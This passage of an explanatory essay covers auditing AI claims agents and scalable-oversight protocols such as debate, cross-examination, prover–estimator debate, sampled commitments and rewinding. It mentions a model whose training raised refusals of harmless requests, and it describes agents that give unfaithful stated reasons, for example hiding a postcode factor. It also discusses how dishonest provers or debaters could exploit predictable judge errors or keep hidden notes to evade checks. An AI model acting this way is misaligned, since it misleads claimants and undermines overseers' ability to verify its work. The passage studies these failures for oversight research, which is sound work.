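| Lapsed | Unpaid | Refers | Refers |
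| Active | Paid | Approves | Approves |
| Active, in grace period | Unpaid | Approves | Refers |

Both agents could give "the policy had lapsed" as their reason for the window claim. An auditor who keeps the file consistent will change the status and the payment together, and so will see only the top two rows. To tell the agents apart, the auditor needs a realistic case in which only one of these changes, here a customer who is late with a payment but still has cover.

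No finite set of tests can rule out every alternative cause. The difference between two causes matters to claimants only if it would change the decision on some possible claim, but the auditor may not have tested that claim. Passing the tests therefore supports the stated reason only over the range of facts that the auditor varied.

### Reasons too vague to test

The reason "The claim did not meet our requirements" doesn't imply whether the decision would change if the policy were active or the postcode were different, so no altered case can contradict it. It scores about zero on gain, but an audit that only counts contradictions would pass it. The auditor should ask several independent readers what the reason implies for each altered case, and fail the reason if they can't tell or don't agree.

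Training can make the problem worse. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model to make its stated rules for handling risky requests consistent with its behaviour. The model often drifted towards claiming that it always followed the principle "be safe". To discourage such vague rules, the researchers had AI judges with conflicting ethical views assess whether each response complied with the stated rule, since these judges are more likely to agree when the rule is precise. They also warn that the data must include both cases where a rule applies and cases where it doesn't. If the claims auditor tested only claims on lapsed policies, "we refer every claim" would predict the decisions as well as the true reason.

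Another option is to make the agent name the smallest change that would reverse its decision. The auditor can then make that change and check whether the decision reverses, but shouldn't judge the answer by how sensible it looks. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that when models were told to pick out the important words first, their proposed changes looked more like a person's but matched the models' own behaviour less well.

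### Changing the behaviour to fit the reason

The insurer could make agent B's stated reason match its behaviour by training it either to admit that the postcode matters or to ignore the postcode. Pres and colleagues tried both approaches with a small Llama model.

Training only the explanations made the stated rules far more informative. Another AI model read each rule and wrote requests that the Llama model should refuse under it. The Llama model refused 36% of these before training and 92% afterwards. Training only the behaviour reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. The rules stayed vague, and an observer predicted refusals less accurately with them than without them. The normalized gain fell from −9% before training to −29%. Training can therefore make a model follow its rules better, according to the judges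 used to train it, without making the rules useful to anyone else for predicting its behaviour.

Explanations can also track behaviour that changes for other reasons. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (*Introspective Coupling*, 2026) trained a model to describe its earlier behaviour while keeping its current behaviour close to the original, but the behaviour still shifted slightly. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour 63% to 82% of the time, depending on the task. Without the constraint, the explanations matched the old behaviour better. An insurer that updates its agent therefore can't assume that the agent's stated reasons are still accurate, and the auditor should test them again.

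Whether changing the behaviour is a defect depends on what the audit is for. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for training models both to describe themselves accurately, which makes them easier to correct, and to follow their stated principles, which makes them easier to describe. For future claimants, changing the behaviour is the better fix, because a more accurate explanation would not get valid claims from Riverside approved.

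If the insurer retrains agent B in March and the auditor then tests February's reason on the new model, the reason will pass and the evidence about the original decision will be lost, which would be a defect for the person claiming for the broken window. The auditor has to test the weights that the insurer committed to in February, so the insurer must keep them for as long as a claimant can complain. The retrained agent needs its own commitment and a new set of altered cases.

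## Validity: checking reasoning that rests on human judgement

Even if the auditor is satisfied that the agent denied the carpet claim because of a slow leak, the claimant can still object that this was a bad reason. The invoice might not describe a slow leak, or the policy might cover slow leaks. These objections concern validity, and here a claims handler can settle them by reading the invoice and the policy.

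Other arguments are too long to read. Say the insurer suspects that the plumbing firm behind the carpet invoice pads its bills. The agent compares 1,000 of the firm's invoices with photos of the jobs and judges whether each one charges for work the firm didn't do. Under the declared rule, if more than half are padded, the insurer stops accepting the firm's invoices as evidence. The agent reports that 551 are padded. At ten minutes an invoice, a handler would need 167 hours to check them all, but the auditor has time for only about 40, a day's work.

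### Judgement as a black box

Computer scientists model this as a computation with an oracle, a function that the computation can query but not inspect. Here each query is an invoice with its photos, and the answer is an experienced handler's verdict. The rest of the computation, counting the verdicts and comparing the total with half, is ordinary arithmetic. An oracle can also stand for a laboratory test or a web search.

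Ordinary interactive proofs don't carry over to computations that rest on human judgement. In sumcheck, the verifier needs the value of an encoded table at a random point, which usually matches no entry in the table. A handler can judge invoice 412 or 413, but usually no invoice corresponds to the random point, so nobody can tell the verifier what the value there should be. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the best-known theorems about interactive proofs are false for computations that consult a black box.

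The insurer could train a model to predict handlers' verdicts and prove what the model computed. But the proof would show only that the model classified invoice 412 as padded, not that a handler would agree.

### Letting a rival choose the step

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI models defend opposite answers and a person decides who wins. For the invoices, it could work as a commit-then-challenge protocol:

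1. The insurer commits to the agent's whole argument, which consists of the 1,000 verdicts and the count.
2. A rival model, run by someone acting for the plumbing firm, looks for a mistake and names one step, such as the verdict on invoice 412.
3. The insurer opens that step, and a handler judges the invoice.
4. If the handler disagrees with the agent, the insurer loses. Otherwise it wins.

The auditor needs one human judgement instead of 1,000 because the rival does the searching.

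In the 2018 theory, an honest debater might need unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues removed this requirement with doubly-efficient debate. The honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than the number of steps in the argument. The judge's work depends mainly on the length of a single question, and the number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

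The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- One of the debaters is honest and can accurately predict what a person would say about any step.
- The debater can write out the argument in full, in steps that a person could check given enough time.
- The person's judgement of the disputed step is correct.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen and colleagues object that the two models may not be equally capable and that perhaps neither is truthful. Two models from the same developer might also share blind spots.

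The third assumption matters more in a debate than in a random audit because the rival chooses which step to check. Suppose handlers misjudge 2% of invoices, or 20 of the 1,000. A rival that could predict these errors would beat an honest agent every time by naming one of those invoices. A random sample of 40 invoices would include, on average, fewer than one of the 20.

### Questioning an isolated copy

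To judge a step, the handler also needs whatever that step relied on. Suppose the agent used its own earlier description of the photos to reach its verdict on invoice 412. If the auditor asks the agent for that description during the debate, the agent can make up one that fits the verdict already in dispute.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by using cross-examination, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano added to debate in 2020. The judge questions a separate copy of the model that hasn't seen the debate, so the copy doesn't know which step the rival has challenged and can't adapt its answer to the challenge. With a language model, the judge can simply ask the question again with the debate removed from the prompt.

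Cross-examination also reduces how much the judge has to read. The rival names the disputed step directly, so the judge reads only that step and its inputs. Without cross-examination, the debaters find the step by repeated halving, as in refereed delegation, and in each round the judge has to read everything the agent was keeping track of at the halfway point.

The copies must not be able to communicate. An insurer that runs the copies itself could tell each one about the dispute, so a commitment is safer in the claims audit. The insurer commits to a description before the rival names a step, and must reveal that same description afterwards.

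### When people disagree

Handlers may disagree about whether an invoice is padded. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the protocol to judgements like this, where the answer is "yes" only with some probability. At each step, the debater states this probability, and the two sides jointly pick a random number that decides whether the argument continues with "yes" or "no". Picking the number jointly prevents either side from steering the result, which is also why the insurer and the auditor chose the agent's random seed together.

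One example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The debater leaves out one study and states a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the rival disputes this, human raters read the study. The debater wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

The margin has to be small because tiny errors at many steps can add up to a large error in the conclusion. The theorem therefore includes a measure of this sensitivity, K. If no judgement's probability changes by more than one percentage point, the probability of the conclusion changes by less than K points. The number of human judgements needed grows with K², so the theorem helps only if K is small, but for some arguments K is as large as the number of steps.

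A constant number of judgements can still be very large. With K = 1, the published protocol accepts the debater's figure only if it is within a sixth of a percentage point of the raters' figure, and it requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that a true conclusion wins at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40%, so the auditor would have to repeat the debate and take the majority result. A more careful proof could probably reduce these numbers a lot. But a panel of 100 raters has a standard error of about 4 points, so a practical version could settle only large disagreements.

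### Flaws that neither side can find

Some arguments are too long to write out in full. A debater can instead split its claim into a few subclaims, let the rival pick one, split that one again, and continue until a person can judge the subclaim that remains. This way, the debaters write out only the branch the rival chooses.

This allows obfuscated arguments, in which both sides know there is a flaw but neither can find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with prime numbers. Suppose a debater claims that a thousand-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick calculation, the Miller–Rabin test, shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The debater divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into four ranges and claims that none of them contains a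 factor.

Exactly one of the four claims is false. To know which, the rival would have to factor the number, which no publicly known method can do in a reasonable time. If the rival guesses, it has a one-in-four chance of picking the false claim, and the debater then splits that range into four smaller ranges. The chance that the rival guesses correctly in all ten rounds is just under one in a million. The paper notes that obfuscated arguments also arose naturally in earlier debate experiments, which Barnes described in 2020.

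Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by requiring the debater to write out every step. That would be impossible here, and also for many other large problems where debate would be most useful.

### Estimating instead of refuting

Brown-Cohen and colleagues solve part of the problem by giving the rival, which they call the estimator, an easier job. The estimator states how likely each subclaim is to be true, and no longer has to find the flaw. The prover, which is making the argument, has to show that one of these estimates is wrong.

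In the prime number example, the estimator can answer that exactly one of the four claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim then has a 75% chance of being true, but the chance that all four are true is zero, which agrees with the quick test. The prover picks a claim and bets that 75% is too high or too low, gaining or losing in proportion to the size of the error. Since the prover can't find the factor either, it gains nothing on average from these bets, and it gains nothing from its original claim that the number is prime.

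If the number is prime, all four claims are true and the 75% estimate is too low. An honest prover can bet on that and win, because a person checks the final claim directly. The rewards increase each round, so a prover that exposes a bad estimate late in the debate more than makes up for its earlier losses.

The paper proves that a suitable estimator always exists and needs only a limited amount of computation beyond the prover's. The bound on this extra computation grows more than eightfold with each additional subclaim, so the prover has to split claims into only a few subclaims at a time.

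The honest prover also needs a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. Otherwise, a dishonest estimator could be badly wrong about the conclusion while being only slightly wrong about each subclaim, leaving the prover with no estimate worth betting against. A prover that can find only unstable arguments may lose even when its conclusion is true, but instability doesn't help it win with a false conclusion. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which invalidated the main theorem, and the July 2026 version corrects this.

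### How sensitive the invoice argument is

The stability of the invoice argument depends on how far the count is above half:

| Invoices the agent calls padded | Wrong verdicts needed if the conclusion is false | ρ | Chance that one random check of these invoices finds a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | 1 | 501 | 0.2% |
| 551 | 51 | 10.8 | 9.3% |
| 667 | 167 | 4.0 | 25% |

The last column is 1/ρ. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) builds a simpler protocol on this relationship. The rival may object that the argument is too sensitive, and the prover loses if the rival shows this. Otherwise the rival picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities worked out from the structure of the argument. For the invoices, it would pick only from the 551 that the agent called padded, because wrongly calling a padded invoice honest can't help the insurer's case.

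If the argument has several levels, the rival's overall chance of finding the flaw is the product of its chances at each level. With ρ = 4 and five levels, it has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of following the flaw all the way down, so a few thousand debates will almost certainly expose it. If each claim has 99 subclaims, an exhaustive search would cover about 9.5 billion branches.

This protocol gives stronger guarantees than the one from 2025. It works for every question rather than only on average over many questions, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other side does. In the 2025 protocol, the estimator has to adapt its strategy to the particular prover it faces. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can find the flaw with substantially fewer judgements, so improving on this would require exploiting some regularity in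 how people judge.

Long chains of reasoning do badly by this measure. If a conclusion needs all 50 of its steps to be correct, ρ is 50. The argument about the carpet has only about three such steps, so it is stable enough, but it is also short enough for a handler to read.

### Forty checks without a rival

Chen and colleagues instead use a single prover with no rival. They start from Barbara, Chiesa and Guan's theorem that no interactive proof can efficiently check every computation that uses an oracle. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes the computation behind this result in terms of drug discovery. A candidate molecule has to pass every test in a long series, and each result is random and independent of the others. If the verifier skips one test, the other results don't show whether the molecule passed it.

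Many arguments are less fragile than this. Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. They argue that conclusions based on human judgement should have this property anyway, because people make mistakes. Their definition also covers arguments in which one answer determines the next question.

Their protocol would check the invoices like this:

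1. The agent goes through all 1,000 invoices, and the insurer sends the auditor a Merkle root that commits it to every question and answer.
2. The insurer proves that it knows answers matching this root, and that the declared rule, applied to them, gives the stated conclusion.
3. The auditor picks 2/ε of the answers at random. With a 5% tolerance, that is 40.
4. The insurer opens those 40, and a handler judges the same invoices.
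5. The auditor accepts if all 40 verdicts match.

The proof in step 2 treats the answers as plain data, so it doesn't need to examine the judgement behind them. Without the proof, the insurer could commit to 1,000 honest verdicts and then state a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. The commitment stops the insurer from giving honest verdicts only on the 40 invoices in the sample.

If the conclusion is false, at least 51 of the 551 "padded" verdicts must be wrong. Forty checks spread over all 1,000 invoices would miss all of these errors about 12% of the time. About 60 checks would reduce this to 5%, and about 90 to 1%. If the auditor instead sampled only from the 551, as Li and colleagues' method suggests, forty checks would miss them all only about 2% of the time.

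With a count of 501, a single wrong verdict could decide the outcome, and forty checks would have only a 4% chance of finding it.

The tolerance has to apply to the true verdicts, which the auditor doesn't know. If the true count were 490, the insurer could change 11 verdicts and report 501. The auditor can prevent this by accepting "more than half" only when the reported count is at least 551. But then the insurer can't prove its case when the true count is between 501 and 550.

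Honest disagreement is harder to deal with. If handlers disagree with an honest agent on 2% of invoices, all 40 verdicts will match only about 45% of the time, so the honest insurer will fail more than half the time. The auditor can allow a few mismatches, but it then needs about 300 checks to tell a 2% rate from a 5% rate with 95% confidence.

An argument that depends on one judgement fails if that judgement is wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. If five handlers all say that the carpet leak was slow, the conclusion still holds if two of them are wrong. But a misleading plumber's invoice could lead all five to make the same mistake.

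Some oracles are much easier to check. If the oracle is a database, someone can encode its contents as a polynomial that the verifier can query at any point, including points that match no entry. Chen and colleagues show that a single query is then enough, even if the computation isn't robust.

### Rewinding the model

The commitment in step 1 is necessary because the insurer controls the agent. An auditor that runs the model itself can rewind it instead. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the verifier saves the model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks a different question. The model has no memory of the earlier question, so it can't adapt its answers to the sample. This works like cross-examination with a single model, and it makes the protocol sound even against a prover with unlimited computing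 power. It fails if the model can keep notes somewhere the verifier doesn't restore.

Guan and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small image classifier that guessed the digit from six visible pixels and was right 59.4% of the time. The computation consulted it on up to 67 million random selections of pixels from one image and took a majority vote on whether the image showed a particular digit. These votes typically had a tolerance of 30% to 32%. To keep the chance of accepting a false result below one in a trillion, the verifier needed a median of 74 to 80 queries, regardless of the computation's size. With the invoices' 5% tolerance, the same formula gives 555 checks.

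Rewinding doesn't help when the insurer runs the agent on its own machines, because the auditor can't know whether the insurer has restored the saved state. Rewinding would suit an auditor that uses its own AI model to review a long file and wants to check that model's work.

### Signed judgements

All these checks require someone to look at the disputed material, which may be private. For example, a handler who judges invoice 412 for the auditor sees photos of a customer's home. Chiesa and colleagues prove that this problem has no general solution, because for some computations with an oracle, any reliable check can reveal the secret data. The result holds even if the verifier does as much work as the original computation, and it extends to debate.

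They avoid this by having the oracle sign its answers. Suppose that when the insurer first asks about each invoice, an independent surveyor judges it and signs the question together with the verdict. The insurer can then prove in zero knowledge that it has 1,000 signed verdicts and that they support its conclusion. The auditor doesn't see any photos or need any further judgements. The argument doesn't have to be robust either, so a count of 501 would be enough.

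The surveyor still has to judge all 1,000 invoices, so this approach saves the auditor's time but not the surveyor's. The auditor also has to trust the surveyor to sign only genuine verdicts and to keep the signing key secret.

### When a formal checker exists

Some steps don't need human judgement because a program can check whether the answer is right. Suppose a model says that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21. It can prove this by adding that:

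```
21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071
```

The checker confirms that 21 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Only a correct answer can have a proof of this kind, because any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must also divide the right-hand side, so it can't be larger than 21.

Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum train "self-proving models", which give an answer and then prove to a verifier that it is correct. Chen and colleagues describe these models as having the usual soundness guarantee, which protects the verifier against false answers whatever the model does. The model only has to succeed at proving its correct answers on average over the questions it receives. Unlike a proof of inference, a self-proving model's proof shows that the answer is right.

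In the claims example, this could cover the calculation of a payout or the dates a policy was active, but not whether a leak was slow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar division for debate. Mathematical subclaims are too sensitive for a stable argument, so the debaters would supply machine-checked proofs for those and use prover–estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

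### Debates between real models

Language models may not debate the way the theorems assume. Li and colleagues cite three studies from 2023 and 2024 as some evidence that debate helps certain weaker language models judge other models' output more accurately. They also cite a large training project for mathematical reasoning, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises that criticism.
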